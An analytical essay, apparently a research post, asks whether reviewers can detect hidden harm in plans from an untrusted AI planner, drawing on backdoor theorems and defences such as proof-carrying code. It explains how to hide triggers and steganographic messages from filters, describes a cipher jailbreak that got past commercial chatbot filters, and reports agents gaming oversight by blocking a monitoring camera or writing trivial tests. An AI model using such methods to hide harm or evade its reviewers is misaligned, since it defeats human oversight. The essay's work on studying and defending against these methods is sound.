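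Christiano's examples mostly involve checking that something works, which an honest producer is happy to demonstrate. A reviewer looking for a backdoor has to establish that no trigger exists, and only the planner, who is hiding the answer, could easily settle the question. If the planner revealed the trigger, a single test would expose the harm. One-way functions are therefore compatible with Christiano's view of ordinary research, but they show that this view can't hold for every artifact from a hostile generator.

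Yudkowsky's argument is different again, because he says none of the difficulties he lists are impossible to overcome in principle, and he thinks people could solve them with a century of work and unlimited attempts. A century of chemistry research would help reviewers assess a plan that exploited an unknown reaction, but not one that depended on a secure pseudorandom generator.

Other impossibility proofs are less useful to a hostile planner. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the theory of undecidable problems to prove that no guardrail can both block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. But a guardrail can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones, and the proof doesn't give the planner a way to generate dangerous programs that look like safe ones.

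### A plan that includes a model

Suppose a planner proposes to reduce tax fraud mainly by installing a model attached to the plan and accepting every filing the model clears. If the model has a backdoor, the planner can sell tax evasion, as in the first section, even if the rest of the plan contains no deception.

The theorems about models apply directly here. Let T(h) be the plan with model h attached. Suppose a reviewer accepts T(h) with probability a when h comes from an honest trainer, and with probability b when h has a backdoor. Anyone with a model of unknown origin could attach it to the plan and use the reviewer's verdict to distinguish honest models from backdoored ones with advantage |a − b|. If the backdoor is undetectable, |a − b| must be negligible. So reviewing plans of this kind is at least as hard as reviewing the models in them.

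The planner can use a signature check if the reviewer can only run the model. If the reviewer can read the weights, the planner needs one of the white-box constructions and a setting where honest planners would attach the same type of model.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors has technical issues that need further work. (One such issue is that the Fourier-feature key has a strength below one, as Bogdanov and colleagues found.) He adds that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. His example is a secret phrase that developers plant in a model so they can shut it down in an emergency. The model might not be able to find the phrase in its own weights, but it could surround itself with code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command. It could also train a successor that lacked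 the backdoor.

Reviewers could use the same methods against a hostile planner. The tax authority might accept the plan but have staff audit a random sample of the filings the model clears. It could also train its own model with its own random numbers, which would remove the planner's control over the weights. Reviewers who approve a plan therefore need to trust an attached model only as far as the rest of the plan relies on it.

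### A valve with a secret code

A plan can also contain a hard problem without any model or program attached. Suppose a plan for running a chemical plant includes this instruction:

*If the sensor reads s with G(s) = y, open the valve.*

G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n, and y is a string of 2n bits written in the plan. Opening the valve would release poisonous gas.

If the planner chose y at random, the chance that some reading opens the valve is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 in 10³⁹ for n = 128. But if the planner picked a secret reading s* and set y = G(s*), then s* opens the valve.

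No efficient reviewer can tell the live plan from the inert one, because a reviewer that could would break G. The proof is the same as for the disk-wiping program in the first section, with a valve in place of the disk.

The reviewer in this example may know everything about chemistry and exactly how the valve works. Everyone agrees on what would be harmful, and the plan is only one line long. The only fact the reviewer lacks is whether any reading matches y.

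The sensor puts some limits on the planner. A thermometer that reports 16 bits has only 65,536 possible readings, so a reviewer could try them all. To use a 128-bit secret, the planner would need eight such readings in a row, or a device that accepts more data, such as a barcode scanner. The live plan is also dangerous only if the planner or an accomplice can influence the sensor after the plan is approved, because random readings would produce the secret reading s* with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

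A sensible reviewer would reject both versions, as with the disk-wiping program. The live plan is harmful enough to satisfy premise 4, but premise 3 fails because neither version looks like an honest plan.

A small change makes the instruction look normal. Suppose the valve releases steam, and the plant manager sometimes needs to enter a code to open it in an emergency. An honest planner might choose a random code s, give it to the manager and write only G(s) in the plan, so other readers can't learn the code. A hostile planner could do the same and secretly keep a copy of s. The two plans come from the same distribution, so even a reviewer with unlimited computing power couldn't tell them apart by reading them. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the reviewer can see that a key exists but can't tell who has it.

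This example satisfies both premises, but it is hardly alarming. The manager can choose a new code, and anyone who reads the plan can see that whoever has the code can open the valve. A more worrying plan would give the reviewer no sign of where to look.

### Hiding a puzzle in ordinary wording

Ball and colleagues remove such signs by hiding a cryptographic puzzle in a text's choice of words. Their theorem concerns output filters, which read a language model's prompt and answer and decide whether to block the answer. They are interested in harm that is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain types of client.

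Ball and colleagues define harm with a "harmfulness oracle", a function H that scores every text. Zero means harmless, and higher scores mean more harm. The oracle represents what would happen if somebody used the text in the real world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it, although both may have been trained on examples of harmful and harmless texts.

The theorem starts with any language model M whose outputs vary enough, and any oracle H. If a certain kind of puzzle is secure, there is also a hostile model M′ and a new oracle H′ such that:

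- M′ can produce texts that H′ scores as about as harmful as M's answers to harmful requests were under H.
- H′ gives almost all of M's ordinary outputs the same scores as H did.
- No efficient filter can distinguish these texts from M's ordinary outputs with more than a negligible advantage, even if it runs for much longer than M.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only slowly. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the version that Ball and colleagues use in 1996. The puzzle's author multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a random number r, and asks for the result of squaring r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder modulo n. The answer is

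r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

The author knows the primes p and q, and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver without the primes has to square ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The author calculates that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

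Extra processors hardly help the solver, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Rivest had needed only a few thousand multiplications to calculate the answer.

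M′ uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful message. The puzzle and the encrypted message together make a string R that looks random to anyone who hasn't done the squarings. (A product of two primes doesn't look entirely random, so M′ includes a scrambled version of n from which a solver can recover a short list of candidates.)

M′ then hides R in an ordinary text. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, under M, the next word is equally likely to be "begin" or "start". M′ chooses with the next bit of R instead of at random, writing "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. Anyone who has M can recalculate the probabilities and read the bit from the word. If the probabilities are unequal, a word may use up only a fraction of a bit, and the method carries the rest forward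 to the next word.

A filter can't distinguish M′'s texts from M's, because choosing words with truly random bits instead of R would give M's ordinary outputs, apart from tiny rounding errors. A filter that could distinguish them could therefore distinguish R from a random string without solving the puzzle.

The text must leave enough free choice of wording to encode all the bits of R. With a 2,048-bit n, the scrambled n and the starting number r would take up about 4,000 bits. At one bit of free choice per word, a plan would need more than 4,000 words just to hold these two numbers. A plan in a strict format would need to be longer still, because it allows little choice of wording.

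Finally, Ball and colleagues define H′. It recovers R from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and bases the text's score on the message's content. If there is no hidden message, it gives the same score as H. Solving the puzzle in the full theorem takes exponentially many squarings, so H′ can't be computed in practice, but it doesn't have to be, because an oracle is a mathematical function.

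### Who decodes the message?

The theorem's weak point is that H′ was designed to decode the hidden message. Ball and colleagues choose the oracle together with the hostile model, so they prove only that harm would be undetectable in some possible world, which may not be ours.

Suppose two plans for a chemical plant contain the same steps, but one says "begin heating" where the other says "start heating". Under H′, the pattern of such choices can make one plan disastrous and the other safe, even though workers in a real plant would do the same things in both cases. The hostile plan looks like an honest one, as premise 3 requires, but premise 4 fails unless somebody or something decodes the pattern and acts on it.

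There are natural processes that nobody can predict in detail, such as next year's weather. To hide harm in one, the planner would need to know the outcome in advance, and so would need a shortcut like the two primes in a time-lock puzzle. Ball and colleagues don't describe a natural process that has one. A planner who simply understood some chemical process better than the reviewer would have an advantage, but another expert could learn to understand it too.

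The plan could instead require the executor to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that their proof also works with easier puzzles. These would make H′ feasible to compute, but would fool only filters that run for much less time than the puzzle takes. At Fabrot's speed, 2 trillion squarings take about a month, so a reviewer with two months could solve the puzzle before deciding, while one with only a week couldn't know what the plan would do. The plan would also have to include the instruction "solve this puzzle and follow the instructions inside", which is a good reason to reject it.

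A human accomplice could decode the message without any such instruction. If the planner and the accomplice shared a secret key, they wouldn't need a slow puzzle. An approved plan could carry orders to the accomplice outside. However, the harm would come from the message rather than the plan's steps, so any other text the planner was allowed to publish could do the same harm.

A reviewer might remove the message by having someone trustworthy rewrite the plan. Ball and colleagues study a similar defence, a filter that edits prompts before they reach a language model. They prove that the filter fails if a secure watermark, a hidden mark showing which model wrote a text, could survive its edits. But watermarks don't yet survive every edit. Aaronson designed one for language models that also depends on how the model makes random choices, and he says that translating the text from another language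 can remove it. He considers it an open question whether a watermark could survive at the level of ideas.

The most plausible decoder is an AI that receives the plan as a prompt and carries it out. Ball and colleagues' main theorem shows that an attacker can hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt so that a hostile language model will decode and obey it, but no filter much faster than the model can detect it. Here the model solves the time-lock puzzle itself, so the theorem doesn't need an oracle with impossible powers. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, one-way functions are enough, and the request stays hidden from every polynomial-time filter.

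Applied to plans, this means a hostile planner and a hostile executor could communicate through a plan that a weaker reviewer had approved. Separating the roles, as Drexler proposes, protects against this only if the planner and executor aren't working together.

In *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on Gluch's MIT lecture, Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem constructs a malicious model. It doesn't imply that attackers can get past the filter on every honestly trained model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) draws a broader conclusion, as its title suggests.

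Some evidence suggests that ordinary models can decode messages that their filters can't. In an experiment that Quanta Magazine describes, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests with a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the models how to decode them. The filters on several commercial chatbots let the requests through, and the models answered them. The attack didn't need a malicious model, but it didn't hide that the prompt contained a code. A reviewer could have blocked the attack by rejecting any text it couldn't read.

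Ball and colleagues accept that their hostile model may seem contrived, but point out that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a reasonable warning about hostile executors, which somebody could build. It is less persuasive for the output theorem, because the thief exploited an existing program, while a hostile planner would have to find or create something that decodes its messages.

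### Can someone else supply the judgment?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, meaning that filters around a powerful but untrusted AI aren't enough to make it safe. They apply this to the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. Developers could use it for research or as a guardrail on AI agents that do have goals.

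Ball and colleagues raise three objections. First, the output theorem shows that a Scientist AI checking experiments for danger can miss harmful proposals even if it is more powerful than the Scientist AI proposing them. Second, if the AI that makes the proposals is trustworthy, it isn't clear why it needs a checker. Third, if a Scientist AI has to be as capable as the agent it guards, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, developers could use the Scientist AI instead of the agent.

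They also argue that safety may sometimes require agency, because the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. This argument depends heavily on the oracle. If the world really performed computation that no reviewer could, a trial might be the only test, but a trial of a catastrophic plan would come too late. Goals and the ability to act also wouldn't help a reviewer solve a time-lock puzzle faster. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers can't always make up for an untrustworthy planner. It doesn't show how to combine intelligence and judgment in one trustworthy AI.

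Bengio's group has since defended the separation, though without mentioning Ball and colleagues' paper. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the system into a generator, which may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and a neutral estimator, which judges those arguments and must approve anything the generator does. They compare this to proof systems in complexity theory, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

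The comparison with proof systems answers part of the criticism. A generator can be useful without being trustworthy, because finding a good idea may be much harder than checking one. But a proof system checks a precise mathematical claim with the prover's help, whereas the filter in Ball and colleagues' theorem receives only a finished text, and nobody has to prove that the text is safe. Aaronson points out that the famous theorems about proof systems all assume a formal statement to verify, and that stating "this AI will be nice" formally may be most of the problem.

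Fornasiere and colleagues also want the estimator's probabilities to reflect its uncertainty. That would be enough for the plan with the poison-gas valve. The estimator couldn't determine whether the instruction was live, but it could report a high risk because an honest planner would be unlikely to write it. A plan that hid a message in its wording would be harder to assess. If a hostile planner had hidden a message in one plan in a thousand, an efficient estimator could do no better than give every plan about a 0.1% chance of containing one. The reviewer would then have to accept all of the plans or none of them, unless it had evidence besides the text.

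## Where does the comparison between backdoored models and plans fail?

The theorems about models apply directly to a plan that has a model attached. But most of a plan describes actions for people or machines to carry out, and the backdoor constructions weren't designed for such descriptions. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a hidden ownership mark for AI agents, borrows the idea of a secret key from the 2022 backdoor paper but builds its own method. Agents reason in several steps, use software tools and form plans that have a meaning as a whole, so the constructions for classifiers can't be reused unchanged.

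Six differences between models and plans affect what a reviewer should conclude from the theorems. Only some of them make the reviewer's job easier than the theorems suggest.

### Steps that nobody can explain

In the white-box proofs, honest models are unreadable too. The Fourier-feature networks contain many random numbers, and the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues requires honest vendors to obfuscate their models. Honest planners, by contrast, usually try to write clearly because someone has to carry out their plans. A reviewer can therefore reject any unexplained step, and most honest planners could provide the explanations. A hostile planner would then have to make its harmful steps seem sensible to someone who had studied them, and the proofs offer no method for doing so.

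However, a plan may be good because of its opaque steps. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A reviewer who required an explanation in advance would have rejected the move.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use Move 37 to discuss a drawback of a training method they developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI agent for how things eventually turn out, so the agent can learn long strategies that nobody understands. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent then has no incentive to pursue strategies whose point the overseer can't see, so it misses any that happen to be very good. The researchers developed the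 method for much more capable AI systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, which could do only limited damage.

Some moves that look inexplicable have explanations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas missing from human games. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero's plan was to move it further, provoking a pawn move, and then retreat to that square. The detour looks like a waste of time until someone points out that the pawn's advance weakens Black's position. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

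Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on such ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four improved. Judging by their scores, together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. This is modest evidence, because the study had no comparison group and the later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers had also kept only ideas that another AI could learn. Even so, one grandmaster who had solved a puzzle about giving up material for space failed on a similar one after studying the solutions. A reviewer who asks for explanations would therefore lose some good plans, but fewer than look opaque at first.

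Researchers have measured a similar loss of accuracy in mathematics. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. It solved 60% of a set of school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They called the gap a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by using one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that the weaker model can check. Together, the two models were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the older method was right only 22.3% of the time, though they suggest that this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

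The study did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Its checker was also trained on problems with known answers, but a reviewer seldom has a correct answer to compare with a plan that nobody has carried out.

An explanation can also be false. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the listener's picture of the world. In its example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think that tucking in the arm is a wasted step. The robot's software searches for the smallest correction that makes its plan look like the best one to the listener, which here is the single fact that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in.

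A dishonest planner could use the same procedure to pick the most persuasive false fact. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook on planning, has a section on such lies. It adds that even a short, true explanation may mislead by omission if it works only because the listener believes something else that is false. A reviewer can easily test a claim about a robot's balance, but many plans depend on claims that are harder to test. Demanding explanations helps only as far as the reviewer can check the facts in them.

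### One run, one future

Snoogle's classifier processes thousands of loan applications, and Snoogle can submit a trigger at any time. An executor usually carries out a plan only once. If the plan's harm depends on a trigger, the trigger must come at the right time, either because an accomplice supplies it or because it occurs on its own.

A planner with no accomplice has to choose between hiding the harm and causing it. Suppose it wants at least a 10% chance of causing the harm. A reviewer who simulates the plan in 100 random futures will miss the harm in at most about one review in 38,000, if the simulations are realistic. An accomplice removes this conflict. The planner can make the harm depend on a secret 128-bit code, which would practically never come up in a simulation but which the accomplice can enter when the plan is carried out.

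A planner may also foresee events that the reviewer can't, and could then hide a failure in a plan without needing a key or an accomplice to trigger it. The reviewer's simulations sample futures according to how likely the reviewer thinks they are. Suppose a plan fails disastrously if a flood coincides with a strike. The reviewer thinks the chance of this is 1 in 100,000, while the planner has good reason to expect both. A hundred simulations would then have a 99.9% chance of missing the disaster.

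If the plan contains a condition about floods and strikes, the reviewer can assume the condition holds, however unlikely it seems, and see what follows. That doesn't work for a weakness the plan never mentions, such as a backup pump on low ground.

Such an attack requires a large advantage in foresight. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the people with the best records at predicting events. An AI planner may therefore foresee more than an ordinary reviewer, but the reviewer can consult a similar AI. The attack also needs much more than parity with the best human forecasters, because the planner must confidently expect something that everyone else considers very unlikely. Private information, such as data from the site that the reviewer doesn't have,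 would help the planner more.

Because a plan is carried out only once, the reviewer also loses some defences. Goldwasser and colleagues repair a suspect answer by querying the model at random inputs. A reviewer can't build the same dam many times under random conditions and compare the results, so they have to use simulations, which may contain their own mistakes. A bank can stop using its classifier after discovering a few bad loans, whereas a plan may do all its damage the first time. A plan that sets up a routine, such as a procedure for checking every tax filing, is more like a model, because the reviewer can test it on many cases and stop it after a few errors.

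### Harm without a trigger

A backdoored model needs a trigger because it has to behave well the rest of the time. A harmful plan doesn't need one if the reviewer doesn't know the fact that makes it harmful. Suppose a plan is for cleaners to mix two products that react to form a poisonous gas. The plan is clearly written and causes harm whenever somebody follows it, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the reaction may still approve it.

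Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this limit formally. Let P(s) be what a judge perceives in situation s. The judge's verdict can depend on s only through P(s), so it equals g(P(s)) for some function g. If two situations s and s′ look the same to the judge, then P(s) = P(s′), and therefore

g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)).

The judge must give the same verdict in both s and s′. In the example, s could be a world where the two products react, and s′ a world where they don't. The reviewer reads the same plan in both worlds and has no information that distinguishes them.

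More computing power doesn't remove this limit. The hidden bands in a Fourier-feature network are in its weights, so a reviewer with enough time could find them. But no analysis of a plan will reveal a fact that is missing from the plan and doesn't follow from anything the reviewer knows. In this respect, reviewing plans is harder than the comparison with backdoors suggests, because the designer of a backdoor depends on a cryptographic assumption, while this planner only has to know more chemistry than the reviewer.

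An experiment or a chemist could supply the missing fact, but Mahran shows that adding a judge helps only if that judge can distinguish situations that none of the others can. Ten reviewers with the same training may therefore be little better than one.

AI research provides some evidence of how well experts can predict the results of plans that nobody has tried to disguise. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed specialists 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. Five specialists voted on each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The specialists also didn't agree much with one another. On average, a specialist's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

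A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to look up older papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

The researchers had picked difficult pairs for the specialists, and 45 is a small sample. Deciding which of two reasonable ideas will score higher also differs from noticing that a plan will poison people. But the effect of training suggests that records of how earlier plans turned out could help a reviewer predict the results of new ones. Such records would not help a reviewer find the trigger of a secure backdoor.

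### What would "almost everywhere" mean for a plan?

In the game that Christiano and colleagues use to study triggers, the backdoored function must agree with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. To apply this condition, someone has to specify the possible inputs, the probability of each, and what counts as the same output. For a plan, the input is everything that might happen while the executor carries it out. Two runs never turn out exactly alike; a lorry might arrive a minute later in one of them, for example. If only identical outcomes counted as the same output, two plans would therefore disagree on almost every input.

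Christiano and colleagues suggest a more flexible condition for functions with numerical outputs. The average squared difference between the two functions must be at most ε, while their outputs on the trigger must differ by at least 1. One could try to adapt this to plans by scoring every outcome for harm.

The result would depend heavily on the scale of the score. Suppose ε is one in a million and the score is the number of deaths. A tampered plan could then cause a disaster with 1,000 extra deaths in at most one future in a trillion, because the squared difference in score would be a million. If the score counted deaths in thousands, the same disaster could happen in up to one future in a million. Nobody has a natural way to choose the scale, or to compare deaths with other kinds of harm, such as the loss of a free press. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem about hidden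 messages by assuming a harmfulness oracle that scores every text.

Without a definition, a planner can't appeal to a theorem about undetectable backdoors in plans, and a reviewer can't calculate how reliably a defence would recognise a trigger. In the comments on John Wentworth's essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one participant tried to place questions about plans in the usual complexity classes. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message that could end the world would be more like a coNP problem, while checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be more like a PSPACE problem. The analogies are useful, but neither question belongs to a complexity class until someone defines it precisely.

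People can still recognise clear cases of harm without a formula, and exact definitions still exist for some parts of a plan, such as an attached model or the program that controls a valve. But if the reviewer relies on a list of forbidden outcomes, a hostile planner can look for harm that the list leaves out. In practice, the vagueness of "harm" therefore helps the planner more than the reviewer.

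### Sending a plan back

In the definition of undetectability, the reviewer receives one artifact and gives one verdict. Someone reviewing a plan can also ask for a different plan, which matters to the argument about whether checking a plan is easier than producing one.

Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than producing one. People who think otherwise often have in mind problems in NP, such as guessing a password. Answers to those problems are easy to check by definition, so they can't show that checking is usually easy. His counterexample is the problem of producing a computer program that eventually stops, or "halts". Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

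A commenter compared this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can make a twelve-inch pile without measuring it. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can ask for a different program instead of settling whether arithmetic contains a contradiction. Another commenter pointed out that the simplest programs that halt, those without loops, are also easy to check.

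A defender of the essay replied that this strategy is less promising against an adversary, because a hostile author will search for a program that looks fine to the customer but isn't. On this view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

The first commenter answered that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching sabotage. A flaw may be hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so the customer could use other AIs to look for flaws. The commenter mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. Lay people can recognise the tricks in some entries fairly quickly after an explanation. Someone else objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that no flaws remain.

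Cryptographic backdoors support part of each argument. In the valve plan from the previous section, anyone who has the secret reading can confirm that it opens the valve. But no efficient critic can find that reading, so other AIs couldn't report it. The reviewer can still say "try again" and ask for a plan without the strange instruction.

Another example from the discussion is a large number with exactly two prime factors, which is easy to make but very hard to check without knowing the factors. The reviewer can send the number back and ask for the factors, which an honest author will have.

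Asking again therefore works when an honest planner can offer something easier to check, but not if every honest version contains the same kind of unreadable part. A bank that wanted random Fourier features could reject one network after another and never receive one it could clear by inspection.

Resubmission also gives a hostile planner more chances. If each harmful plan has a 1% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. The planner may also learn from each rejection what the reviewer looks for. The reviewer can reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts and treating repeated rejections as evidence against the planner.

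Approving a plan in stages lets the reviewer see the results of one stage before allowing the next. But an early stage can corrupt the evidence the reviewer will use later. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a simple simulated world learned to block the camera that monitored its work so that it could score twice. In another, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer and so were trivial to pass. Each test was valid, so a reviewer who approved the tests as a separate stage might have seen nothing wrong.

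Their training method prevented both tricks because it didn't reward the agent for what happened in later steps. Such tricks could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual results. A planner that is already hostile might try them no matter how its developers trained it. A reviewer who approves a plan in stages should therefore consider what each stage makes possible later, and should not rely on measurements that the planner can influence. Even then, a stage that can't be undone may do harm before the reviewer sees any results.

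### A designer with a secret

Every undetectable backdoor in the proofs has a designer who chooses a secret and keeps it, whereas an AI's motives arise from training and nobody needs to have planned them. This difference matters because Christiano and colleagues developed their game partly to study "deceptive alignment", the possibility that an AI behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. In their analogy, a fully cooperative AI is the original function, a deceptive one is the backdoored function, and the trigger is any situation in which the AI can tell that it is no longer in training.

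Christiano and colleagues concede that their analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment has a flaw. In their game, defence is possible because the attacker must plant a backdoor that works for a randomly chosen trigger. Deceptive alignment has no such restriction. The AI's own reasoning, which would depend on its design and training data, would determine when it misbehaves. According to ARC, an attacker with no restrictions always wins the game, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic as a description of training.

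One of the most promising defences is to train new models on the suspect model's answers and let them vote. A defender with unlimited computing time should win the game this way if a deceptive AI and a cooperative one disagree very rarely. ARC considers this assumption reasonable because, if the two disagreed often during training, training would remove the deceptive behaviour. But if ordinary training made the first AI deceptive, it may make the new ones deceptive for the same reasons, and they would then vote with the AI they were meant to check.

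The lack of a designer also helps the defender, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that poisoned labels can't produce one either.

However, these points concern how the planner became hostile, while a reviewer has to judge the plan itself. A capable AI that has become hostile, for whatever reason, can backdoor its own plans by choosing a random code s, writing G(s) into a plan and remembering s. It doesn't need cryptography hidden in its weights, because it can use a published method.

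An AI planner has less privacy than a human designer, since every step of its reasoning runs on computers that someone else may control. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation. With such a record, a reviewer of the plan containing G(s) could run G on each string in the record and check whether any output matched G(s). This would fail if the planner had stored s in a form that the reviewer couldn't recognise, and most of what happens inside a neural network is still hard for people to read.

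### Whom the differences favour

| Feature | In the proofs | In plans | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Honest artifacts look random or obfuscated | Honest planners can usually explain their steps | The reviewer, if it can check the explanations and accept the loss of some good plans |
| Number of runs | A model answers many inputs, and the attacker can send the trigger later | An executor usually acts once, and events or an accomplice must supply the trigger | The reviewer, unless the planner has an accomplice or far better foresight |
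| What the reviewer lacks | Computing time or the key | Often knowledge of the world | The planner, until the reviewer learns the missing facts |
| Definition of a backdoor | The tampered function differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs | Nobody has a complete formal measure of harm | Neither in theory, but the planner in practice |
| Review procedure | One artifact and one verdict | The reviewer can ask for another plan or approve one in stages | The reviewer, if it limits the attempts and controls the measurements |
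| Source of the hidden behaviour | A designer with a secret | Training shapes the planner's motives, but a hostile planner can design its own plans | Mixed when the reviewer examines the planner, and neither side when it examines only the plan |

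## What can a reviewer demand instead of searching for hidden harm?

No efficient search finds every backdoor, but a reviewer can require the generator to supply evidence that an artifact is safe, and reject any artifact without it. The undetectability theorems prove that honest and hostile artifacts look alike, but a hostile generator may still be unable to produce the evidence, because its artifact isn't safe. The drawback is that the reviewer also rejects honest artifacts whose makers can't supply the evidence.

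The evidence might be a mathematical proof, a plan written in a deliberately limited language, a record of how the artifact was made, or a debate between AI systems that a weaker judge can follow.

### Proofs that come with the program

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced "proof-carrying code" in 1996, for programs that run inside an operating system. The owner of the computer publishes a safety rule, such as "never write to memory outside this block". Anyone who submits a program must attach a proof that it obeys the rule, and a small program checks the proof line by line. Finding the proof may take great effort, but the author does that work. The owner doesn't need to trust the author or know how the author found the proof.

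Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that AI models suit this arrangement, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker can also handle proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, two independently written checkers accepted it, although another mathematician noted that no human understood it yet. A reviewer could likewise accept a program whose proof passes the checker, even if no person understands the proof.

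Checkers can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let Lean accept a false result about the Collatz conjecture. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written the core of Lean's checker in several programming languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to appear in two versions. A hostile author would look for such bugs, so a reviewer should use more than one checker.

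Until recently, these proofs took too much work for most people. The one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude took existing tests, which feed a library many generated inputs, and turned them into statements about every input up to a certain size. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* adds that the proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, and that Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the repaired versions safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

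A proof about every input also covers a backdoor's triggers, however rare they are. If a trigger made the program crash, the claim that the program never crashes would be false, so nobody could prove it. But a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which let an intruder run commands without crashing anything, would not violate that claim.

The bank could ask Snoogle to prove something more useful, for example that whenever the classifier approves a loan, it would also approve a smaller loan to the same applicant. Suppose the trigger fits into the last digits of the amount, so that Snoogle can get approval for an amount close to any figure. A backdoored classifier that obeyed the rule would then have to approve almost every loan, and the bank would notice. Snoogle would need to put the trigger somewhere else, such as in a scanned document. The bank would also have to reject any accurate, honest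 classifier that occasionally broke the rule, as many ordinary neural networks probably would.

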